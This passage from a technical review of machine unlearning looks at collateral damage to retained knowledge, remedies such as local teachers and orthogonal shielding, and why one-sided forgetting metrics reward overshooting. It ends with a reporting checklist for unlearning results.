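The condition is easier to understand through the angle between the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r. An update of length R can raise the forget loss by at most R × ‖g_f‖. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and the developer allows no rise in the retain loss, the best update is at right angles to g_r. It achieves √(1 − c²) of that maximum, where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. This share is 99% when c is 0.1, 44% when c is 0.9, and 14% when c is 0.99. It is zero if the forget and retain sets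 are identical.

Chen, Niu and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with forget sets that ranged from a complete class to a random mixture of all classes. Hardness rose with the share of mixed images, with a correlation of 0.99 over five settings. When three quarters of the forget set was mixed, only their own method, which calculates each update from the hardness, noticeably improved one goal without harming the other. When the whole set was mixed, even that method damaged the retain set when it had to raise the forget loss.

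"Unavoidable" applies to a single small update, because the gradients give the slope of the loss only at the model's current position. A longer route might first harm the retained knowledge and then restore it. It is also possible that the first steps do no harm but later ones do. At the end of ordinary training, the gradients over all the data roughly cancel out, so g_f and g_r should point in nearly opposite directions, and forgetting should not conflict with retaining. In the experiments, hardness rose as unlearning went on.

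The condition also concerns the average loss on the retain set, so an update can satisfy it by improving the model's knowledge of history while damaging its knowledge of virology. Any rise in the forget loss also counts as progress. Chen, Niu and colleagues found unlearning harder on a version of TOFU whose retain set contains paraphrases of the forget answers, even though a correct removal would leave those answers alone. Some of the "unavoidable" loss therefore comes from demanding too much forgetting.

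### How far the damage spreads in language models

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage falls off with distance. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and had two language models unlearn each set separately. They compared perplexity before and after, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If perplexity doubles, the typical token has become half as likely. For Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

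| Passages | Perplexity, after / before | Questions right before (%) | Questions right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Perplexity falls steadily with distance from the forget set, and the order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods. On the questions, however, accuracy fell by 9 points on the forget set and by 3 to 4 points on everything else, with almost no difference between the same topic and other topics. Much of the damage from this method, which used no retain-set training, was therefore general. The tradeoff was also poor, since the model lost about a third as much on unrelated topics as on the passages it was meant to forget.

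The other two methods were NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the word to be forgotten. Both did less damage elsewhere, but they also removed less, raising perplexity on the forget set by only 5–65%. The lower damage therefore doesn't show that they are more precise.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they calculated 80 features of the texts, such as their length, variety and distance from each other in meaning. They trained a statistical model to predict from these features the damage to the evaluation set relative to the damage to the forget set, and tested it on topics left out of its training.

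The best of three statistical models in each case explained 82–85% of the variation for Llama and 53–87% for Qwen2.5-7B. On a tenth topic, held out until the end, the range was 58–89%. The choice of statistical model mattered a great deal on that topic. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one explained 75% and another 26%. Some of the success probably comes from detecting that two sets share a topic. The most useful single feature was the distance between the average meanings of the two sets.

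Su and colleagues recommend the predictions mainly for ranking risky removals, but they report conflicting figures for how well the predictions do this. They give rank correlations of 0.86–0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, but elsewhere give 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, apparently from the same test. The method would be a good way to choose between forget sets if the higher figures are right, but only a rough guide if the lower one is. Either way, a developer could use it to decide which neighbouring subjects to test first.

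### Better targets for the forget set

Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to the targets used for the forget set. Random labels are the wrong targets because a network retrained without the removed images of couches would still recognise about half of them. They instead train a small network, the local teacher, on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the removed ones. The main network then learns to copy the teacher's predictions for the removed images while also training on the retained ones. The process took about a seventh as long as retraining.

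As the table of couch results shows, this method came much closer to the retrained network than gradient ascent did. The teacher had to be trained on retained images similar to the removed ones. With a teacher trained on random retained images, accuracy on the removed couches fell to 20.0%, below the retrained network's 47.4%. Removing 90% of the couches was harder and lowered accuracy on the remaining ones by 23 points. The method also needs retained examples that resemble the forget set, which a developer removing an entire field of knowledge may not have.

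### Sampling retained examples near the target

Another remedy is to train more often on the retained examples at greatest risk. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the retained examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's activations. The closest example has the highest chance of being selected for training, and this advantage shrinks steadily with rank until it disappears.

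They tested this on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, as the last addition to a method that uses reinforcement learning to make Llama-3-8B refuse questions about the target. Scores measure overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. The two versions use different learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO:

| Model | Retained neighbours | Leftover knowledge, average | Leftover knowledge under attack |
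|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| PPO, even sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO, sampling near the target | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, even sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, sampling near the target | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Sampling near the target recovered about a quarter of the lost neighbouring knowledge, but it lowered resistance to attack by 5.7 points in one version and 2.5 in the other. The average leftover knowledge hardly changed, because it combines direct questions, which the model answered less often, with adversarial prompts, which extracted more.

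For RMU, Li and colleagues had instead chosen retain text unlike the target, because similar text tended to bring the knowledge back. The two findings are compatible, since facts about a person's colleagues can be close to the target without containing it, while a harmless virology paper may contain some of the knowledge RMU is meant to remove.

### Shielding harmless directions

Developers can also restrict the update itself. In the linear example, they could remove the part of f that points in the same direction as x and move the parameters only along what is left. The prediction at x would not change. But with a similarity of 0.9, the same step size would move the prediction at f only 19% as far, because 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If f lay entirely within the protected directions, the restricted update could not make the model forget it.

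*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The method runs 2,076 harmless questions through the model, each the counterpart of a dangerous one, and finds the directions that account for 95% of the activations' strength. It then lets gradient ascent change a layer's response only to the remaining directions. The protected directions took up just 8% of the dimensions in the modified layers, which seems to leave plenty of room for forgetting.

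The motivation includes separating vaccine research from work on more infectious viruses, but the removal experiments used hacking texts, not biology:

| Model (share protected) | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after (%) | MMLU, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (95%) | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (95%) | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B (95%) | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
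| Granite-4.2-3B (95%) | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B (99%) | 38.4 → 33.3 | 52.4 → 43.3 |

Three models kept nearly all the dangerous knowledge. The fourth lost much of it, along with 20 points of general knowledge, and a stronger shield restored some of both. The method did change behaviour, cutting Qwen's compliance with dangerous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%. Ronchetti accepts that the method mostly teaches refusal and leaves the facts in place.

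Ronchetti also reports that the models kept at least 99.6% "boundary accuracy" on harmless questions, but this measure counts any response that isn't a refusal, even a wrong one. A version of Qwen without the shield lost no boundary accuracy either, so the result isn't evidence that the shield protected anything. The method's apparent resistance to relearning doesn't mean much either, because Qwen's score had fallen by only about one point before that test, which left almost nothing to recover.

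### Method and overlap

In the linear formula, the damage is the product of the step, the error and the similarity, so it can't be divided into a fixed percentage caused by the method and a fixed percentage caused by the overlap. Experiments can still vary one while holding the other constant.

The couch experiments compared two methods, gradient ascent and the local teacher, which started from networks trained on the same pictures and had to forget the same couches. The local teacher came closer to the right amount of forgetting, yet it lowered performance on the retained couches by 2 points instead of 33 and on new ones by 7 instead of 19. Most of the damage from gradient ascent was therefore avoidable. *RA²* offers similar evidence from a language model, where the reversed push left the usual scores intact but ruined performance on harmless questions with a dangerous term among the options.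 Granite's losses also look like a fault of the method, since hacking has little in common with most MMLU subjects.

Wybitul and Rudner (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, compared six models that differ in how much the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep overlap inside the model. They used the same data and unlearning methods for each. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about four times less of the knowledge to keep under two methods, but only 1.3 times less under a third. Overlap therefore causes damage, but how much depends on the method.

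This kind of overlap is a property of a particular model, and a developer can reduce it during training. Overlap in the subject matter is harder to deal with, because the same fact may help both a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon, and no method can remove it for only one of them. If a model trained without the dangerous texts would also lack some harmless knowledge, the loss of that knowledge comes from the developer's choice of what to remove, not from the removal method.

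## Metrics that count one error and metrics that count both

Suppose a developer tries several removal methods and keeps the model that gets the fewest forget questions right. If retrained models get a third of the questions right, a model that also gets a third right has lost about what it should. But a model that answers everything with the same repeated word gets none right, so the developer will keep that one.

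Any one-sided metric rewards overshooting. Let f be the share of forget questions that a model answers correctly, r the share that a retrained model answers correctly, and s(f) a score that rises whenever f falls. If r is above zero, s(0) is greater than s(r), so a model that answers every forget question wrong outscores the retrained model, even though the retrained model is the correct result by definition.

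The flaw does no harm while every candidate still undershoots, because a lower score is better until it reaches r. It also does no harm if r is zero, as it nearly is for exact recall of an invented fact. But a developer can't be sure either condition holds without knowing r, and a developer who knows r can use a metric that counts both errors.

Khan and colleagues show how badly rankings can go wrong below r. They applied six methods to models that answer questions about images, with three sizes of training step, and measured how far each result was from a retrained model:

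distance = |forget accuracy − retrained forget accuracy| + |retain accuracy − retrained retain accuracy|

With the smallest steps, ranking the methods by low forget accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by closeness to the retrained model. For LLaVA, the main model in the study, the rank correlations on two benchmarks were 0.87 and 0.96 with the smallest steps, but −1.00 and −0.87 with the largest. Training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy at every step size, and with the largest steps it also left the model furthest from the retrained one. Part of this follows from how the distance is calculated, since forget accuracy is one of its terms. But the models didn't have to end up below r, and with the largest steps five of the six methods overshot.

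### One-sided scores in use

Papers from 2026 still use one-sided scores. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a small language model to write new unlearning objectives as code and refine the ones that test best. It reports one minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and treats higher values as better. Its best result, 0.75, is the score a model would get by guessing on every question.

On TOFU they removed 10 of the invented authors and scored forgetting as one minus the overlap with the correct answer, and as one minus its probability:

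| Model | 1 − overlap | 1 − probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| EvoMU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The paper ranks the highest values first, so EvoMU and gradient ascent tie for first place on the overlap metric. They tie for last among the six methods tested when ranked by how close they come to the retrained model's 0.61. A retrained model's wrong answers still share a good deal of wording with the right ones, while EvoMU's answers share almost none.

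A reader can correct for this in a table. The larger problem is that Batorski and Swoboda used a similar score to choose among 65 candidate objectives in each search. Half of the score is utility and half is the average of the forgetting scores. If those are the columns above, the retrained model would get 0.68, NPO 0.70, gradient ascent 0.78 and EvoMU 0.82. A search using this score would choose any of the three methods over a perfect removal.

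The same search came much closer to the target on MUSE's BBC articles, where the scores include PrivLeak, the two-sided measure of exposure. Verbatim recall was 18.6, compared with 20.8 for the retrained model, and PrivLeak was only +4.4%. Automated search can evidently find objectives that don't overshoot.

### Progress cut off at 1

Some researchers measure how far a model has moved from the original towards the retrained one. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* defines this as:

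progress = |unlearned − original| / |retrained − original|

Clipping changes any value above 1 to 1. On the BBC articles, verbatim recall was 58.4 for MUSE's original model and 20.8 for its retrained one, a difference of 37.6. An unlearned model with a recall of 20.8 has made progress of 37.6 / 37.6 = 1. A model with a recall of zero gets 58.4 / 37.6 = 1.55, which is clipped to 1. The two models get the same score because clipping removes the reward for overshooting without adding a penalty.

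The paper's own results include an example. Its method adds a term that pushes activations on forget text away from those on retain text. Adding the term to gradient ascent with retain-set training raised the overall score on the BBC articles from 0.476 to 0.563. Verbatim recall fell from 24.1 to 3.5, far past the target, and PrivLeak went from −87.8% to +99.7%, so an outsider could still recognise the removed articles. The paper reports the change in PrivLeak as its largest regression and finds that a weaker version of the term brings PrivLeak through zero.

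The absolute value in the formula causes a separate problem, because it makes a move in the wrong direction count as progress. Task Vector, a method in MUSE, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in its parameters. This raised the score on forget questions from 63.9 to 66.2, further from the retrained model's 33.1, but it would count as 7% progress under the formula.

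Both problems are easy to fix by scoring a model as 1 − |1 − p|, where p is its signed progress without the cut-off. This score is 0 for the original model and 1 for the retrained one, and it falls again when p exceeds 1. The model with no verbatim recall would get 0.45.

A two-sided formula still needs the right target. For WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the same paper uses 25% in place of the retrained model's score. Zephyr-7B began at 44.0%, and the best version with the added term reached 26.0%, which gives a progress score of 0.95. If the right score were 30%, a model that stopped exactly there would get only (44 − 30) / (44 − 25) = 0.74. The paper calls the 25% target conservative because a real retrained model would probably score higher, which would make true progress larger. That holds for a model that undershoots, but if the right score were 30%, the 25% target would hide the best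 version's overshoot of four points.

### Whether a retain score fills the gap

Researchers usually combine a forget score with a score for retained knowledge, so that a model that has lost everything does badly overall.

Combining a forgetting score with a utility score catches total collapse. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) multiplies the two, with utility set to zero when the model does no better than chance on MMLU. Two of the paper's models, including one made with its own method, scored 0.00 for removing dangerous knowledge.

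Smaller overshoots can still raise the score. The utility score in that product is (MMLU accuracy − 25%) / 75%. If the forgetting score is one minus the same expression for WMDP accuracy, and the right WMDP score is 37%, then a model that scores 37% on WMDP and 60% on MMLU gets 0.84 × 0.467 = 0.39. Pushing WMDP accuracy down to 25% raises the forgetting score to 1, so the overshooting model scores higher as long as its MMLU accuracy stays above 54.4%. A developer could lose more than five points of MMLU accuracy by removing harmless computing knowledge, and the score would still go up.

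Overshooting on the removed material need not lower retained knowledge. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tested its added term with SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Utility rose from 0.673 to 0.698, the highest of any method in that comparison, and the overall score rose from 0.774 to 0.813. But PrivLeak went from −48.7% to +55.0%, so the removed answers were about as exposed as before, in the opposite direction.

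A retain score can also miss damage to the model's writing. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) take the percentage reduction in correct answers to forget questions and subtract the percentage loss on retained questions, with another language model as the judge. On TOFU, a method called JensUn got 98.0 for forgetting and lost 9.6 on retained questions, for a total of 88.3, the second highest of the nine methods. But when the judge compared the unlearned model's writing with the original's, it preferred the unlearned model only 11% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The unlearned model had also become very repetitive. RMU had a slightly lower total, 85.9, but won 50.5% of its comparisons.

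MMLU accuracy had fallen by only 1.3 points, but Yüce and colleagues found JensUn's problem because they looked for it. On their other benchmark, which is about real people, JensUn won 46.5% of its comparisons. The damage therefore also depends on the setting, and a clean result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a clean result on another.

The model with the highest combined score can write worse than one that scores slightly lower. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* varied the strength of its added term on a smaller Llama model. The highest-scoring setting reached 0.785, and a classifier gave its answers to forget questions an average 59% probability of being clean text. A weaker setting scored 0.766, and its answers averaged 89%.

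A retain score can also miss damage to knowledge close to the target, because it measures only what is in the retain set. RMU reduced Zephyr's virology score to chance level, while the model's MMLU average fell by one point. A larger retain set helps, but it would have to include the nearby knowledge most at risk, and averaging could still make the damage look small.

### Scores with a target

The simplest two-sided metric is the absolute gap between an unlearned model's score and a retrained model's. It is easy to compute and explain, but a close match between averages is weak evidence of good removal. In the unlearning competition, Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy often got very different results on their stricter test.

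TOFU compares whole distributions. Its "forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the truth ratios, which measure how strongly a model favours the correct answer to each question over wrong ones. For every possible value, the test takes the share of questions with a ratio below it in the unlearned model and in the retrained model, and finds the largest difference between the two shares. A shift in either direction makes the difference larger and the p-value smaller. (Yüce and colleagues use the name "forget quality" for their one-sided forgetting score, which has nothing to do with this test.)

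One-sided and two-sided metrics can rank the same method at opposite extremes. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* compared eleven methods on the 8-billion-parameter model. RMU scored best on all three one-sided measures of leftover knowledge: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap with it, and how much of it the model could complete from a short opening. It scored worst on forget quality, which is two-sided, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

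Only one of the 22 results across two model sizes had a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. That result came from gradient ascent with retain-set training and the added term on the 3-billion-parameter model, where the p-value was 0.52 and PrivLeak was +6.4%. The paper's overall score still ranked it slightly below SimNPO with the added term, which had better utility but a p-value of 0.004.

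Forget quality does not show the direction of an error. RMU's PrivLeak in that comparison was +63.9% and UNDIAL's was −78.9%, yet both had p-values below 10⁻¹¹. The threshold also becomes stricter as the forget set grows. At the 5% level, the largest difference that passes is about 1.36 × √(2/n) for n questions. A difference of 30 percentage points passes with two authors to forget (40 questions), but the limit is just under 10 points with 20 authors (400 questions). A p-value above 0.05 on the small forget set may only mean that there was too little data to detect a failure. Reporting the difference alongside the p-value would avoid this problem.

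The competition's estimate of ε, from the two-directional definition of unlearning, is the strictest of these metrics. For a given forget example, let a be the rate at which the judge mistakes unlearned models for retrained ones, and b the rate of the opposite mistake. Then:

ε = the larger of log((1 − δ − a) / b) and log((1 − δ − b) / a)

If the judge can only guess, a and b are both 50%, and with δ = 0 both logarithms are zero. If a is 10% and b is 20%, the logarithms are log(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50 and log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08, and ε is the larger of the two, 2.08. Triantafillou and colleagues tried many cut-offs for each example and kept the most successful judge.

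Each example then earns points, which halve with every increase of 0.5 in ε. The example with ε = 2.08 earns a sixteenth as many as one with ε near zero. The final score is the average number of points, multiplied by the model's accuracy on retained data and on new data, each as a fraction of the retrained models' accuracy. The method with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the network's parameters, and it lost more than any other method when the organisers took accuracy into account.

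As with forget quality, a developer can't tell from ε which way to adjust the method. Estimating ε also takes a lot of compute. The competition used 512 retrained models for one forget set, and the later analysis used 1,024 models of each kind for every estimate. Triantafillou and colleagues found that reusing models gave nearly the same ranking with less compute, though the version that needed the least, which the competition used, underrated one of the leading methods. They also concede that an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning, unless a method tested once can be trusted on new data. When they applied the methods to a handwriting dataset with little or no retuning, only some of the competition's leaders still beat the older methods.

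### A worked comparison

MUSE gives enough information to try the distance from Khan and colleagues on language models. Lee and colleagues asked questions about the BBC articles that the model should forget and those it should keep, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The retrained model got 33.1 and 55.0. Gaps and distances here follow from the published scores:

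| Model | Forget questions | Retain questions | Forget gap | Retain gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with KL term | 49.0 | 45.4 | +15.9 | −9.6 | 25.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 50.2 | 44.8 | +17.1 | −10.2 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 31.0 | 27.3 | −2.1 | −27.7 | 29.8 |
| Original, untouched | 63.9 | 55.2 | +30.8 | +0.2 | 31.0 |
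| Task Vector | 66.2 | 55.8 | +33.1 | +0.8 | 33.9 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 54.6 | 40.5 | +21.5 | −14.5 | 36.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 21.2 | 28.3 | −11.9 | −26.7 | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −33.1 | −55.0 | 88.1 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −33.1 | −55.0 | 88.1 |

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO tie for first on forgetting and for last on distance. Lee and colleagues treat lower scores on the forget questions as better and write that most methods do "exceptionally well" at removing what the model memorised, often scoring below the retrained model. However, they count errors in both directions when they judge exposure, and a method passes if its PrivLeak is within 5% of zero.

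Ranking by distance gives a much more sensible order, but the untouched model ranks above five of the eight methods. It is 31.0 points from the target because it has removed nothing, though it has also damaged nothing. Gradient ascent with retain-set training removed very nearly the right amount but lost half of the retained knowledge, which puts it almost the same distance away. Readers can't tell from a single number whether a model removed nothing or removed what it should have and damaged other knowledge.

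The top-ranked model also depends on how much weight each gap gets. The distance weights both gaps equally, which puts NPO with the KL term first. It stays first only while the forget gap gets between about 39% and 57% of the weight. Below that range the untouched model ranks first, and above it gradient ascent with retain-set training does. Khan and colleagues describe their distance as one such choice of weights and use it to test other metrics, not as a general way to pick a method.

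It is better to report the two gaps separately, with their signs, and to set a limit for each. With a limit of 10 points, gradient ascent with retain-set training passes on the forget questions and fails on the retain questions. NPO with the KL term does the reverse. None of the eight methods passes both, and reporting that describes these results more fairly than any ranking would. A developer who wants a safety margin can move the target or loosen the limit on one side, provided the report states the size of the margin.

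The limits can differ between the two directions. Scoring slightly higher than the retrained model on retained questions, as Task Vector did, harms nobody unless the extra accuracy comes from memorising people's records more closely. For private data, measuring both gaps is still not enough. NPO with the KL term had the smallest distance, but its PrivLeak was −95.8%, which means the removed articles were almost as easy to recognise as before.

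### Checks before any score

A two-sided metric is meaningless if the original and retrained models hardly differ, because leaving the original model unchanged would then score very well. Khan and colleagues therefore propose three validity conditions and do not interpret scores from any experiment that fails one.

The data check tests whether there was anything to remove. The original model must answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget questions correctly than the retrained model, and the two must score within 3 points of each other on retained questions. The retain set must also contain no copies of forget questions. The 15-point minimum is about three standard errors with 100 questions. Khan and colleagues describe it as a design choice, and they kept to it when one of their own settings fell short by a point.

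MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles, failed under their training procedure. The original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%. Differences between unlearning methods would have to fit within that 12.7-point gap and would be about as large as the sampling error. MMBench, a collection of questions about images, failed until the researchers removed duplicates. It has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options in a new order. A random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so methods that train on retained data keep teaching the model what it is supposed to forget.

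The same limits can be applied to MUSE, although its scores measure overlap rather than accuracy. The BBC articles pass, since the original and retrained models differ by 30.8 points on the forget questions and 0.2 on the retained questions. The Harry Potter books fail because the original model scored 66.9 on the retained questions and the retrained model scored 74.5, so a removal that left the retained knowledge unchanged would already be 7.6 points from the target.

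To check the scorer, Khan and colleagues ran a placebo test in which it marked a wrong option as if it were the right one. Some evaluation code leaves the answer options out of the prompt and accepts any response that contains the right letter. With that rule, an untrained model scored 87% against the right letter and 84% against a wrong one, so the scorer was measuring almost nothing. On properly trained models, the same rule shrank the difference between original and retrained from 18 points to 4 on one benchmark and to −1 on the other, so on both benchmarks the model would have looked as if it had never learned the material.

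The last check is on the training code. The researchers introduced known mistakes one at a time and measured how much more the model improved on the forget questions than on new ones. The difference was 31 points with correct code, 2 points with training for a single pass, and −4 points with the loss computed over the question as well as the answer. Both faulty runs finished without an error message. Two other suspected bugs made no difference. The check on the data would have caught both harmful bugs, so a team with little time should start there.

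### Targets when nobody can retrain

Nobody has a retrained copy of a large commercial model, so evaluators need a substitute. Each kind of substitute can hide overshooting in a different way.

Researchers usually test removal by teaching a released model something new, removing it, and comparing the result with a copy that was never taught it. TOFU, MUSE and the image experiments all work this way. Khan and colleagues warn that knowledge from a late round of training may be easier to remove than knowledge from a model's original training. Their results give another reason for caution, because a different method came closest to the retrained model at each step size. Such a test can show that a method is able to match a model that never learned the material, but the same settings may fail to do so on a larger model.

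Holdout data supply a target without a second model, as in SCRUB's rewinding procedure. Measuring the original model's holdout score before the removal keeps any damage from the removal out of the target. The original may do slightly better on unseen articles than a retrained model would, because it also learned from the forget set, but the difference should be minor if the forget set is small. A capability such as virology has no such holdout set, because no part of the subject is both similar to the rest and independent of it.

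For capabilities, the closest substitute is a model trained on filtered data, like the baseline in the DETER experiments or the Deep Ignorance models. This requires a full training run, and any mistakes in the filter carry over to the target. More than half of what DETER's filter removed wasn't medical, so the filtered model probably knows too little about neighbouring subjects. An unlearned model could lose the same harmless knowledge and still appear to match the target perfectly. Where nobody has trained a filtered model, evaluators can read the test questions and estimate what a model without the dangerous knowledge would score, as Easley and Farquhar did for WMDP. Even a rough range is better than assuming the answer is zero.

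### Noise and hidden differences

Retrained models vary in accuracy. If their accuracy follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two of them will differ by about 1.13σ on average. Golatkar and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.5 points when they retrained small image classifiers, which would give an average difference of about 5 points between two correct models. Even a perfect removal should therefore not be expected to have a distance of zero. Lee and colleagues compare their methods with one retrained model, so the 1.8-point lead of NPO with the KL term over gradient ascent with the same term may well be chance.

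A single reference model can produce stranger results. On one of Khan and colleagues' benchmarks, a membership test separated forget questions from unseen ones better in the retrained model (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the original (0.01), even though the retrained model had never trained on either set. If lower exposure counted as better forgetting, the original model would rank above the retrained model it is supposed to match.

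Matching scores can also conceal leftover knowledge. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA on questions with the answer options in four different orders, so that it would learn the content of the answers and not just their letters. After unlearning, they took the forget questions that the models got wrong in the usual order and rearranged the options. On one benchmark, the unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On the other benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so the problem doesn't always arise. Where it does, forget accuracy can be at or below the retrained level even though the model retains many of the answers, so removal can overshoot on one form of a question while undershooting on the underlying fact.

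The models' behaviour on new material supports this. The further unlearning had lowered a model's forget accuracy, the less often its answers matched the retrained model's on test questions that neither had trained on. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95, or between 0.68 and 0.89 after the researchers excluded collapsed models. Measuring agreement on unseen questions takes one extra test run and can reveal differences between models whose averages match. It won't reveal differences in activations, which matter most when anyone can download the model.

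### A reporting checklist

Anyone publishing or relying on an unlearning result should be able to find the following:

- the target score and its source, with any safety margin given separately
- evidence that the original model had learned the material, that the retain set contains no copies of it, and that the scorer marks wrong answers as wrong
- the untouched model's scores, in the same table as the unlearned models'
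- the forget gap and the retain gap, each with its sign and a limit chosen in advance
- results for several step sizes or training lengths
- scores on the target's closest neighbours, including subjects missing from the retain set
- sample answers to forget questions, with the share that are nonsense
- the spread among retrained models, or a plain statement that there was only one
- for private records, exposure in both directions for the worst-affected records as well as on average
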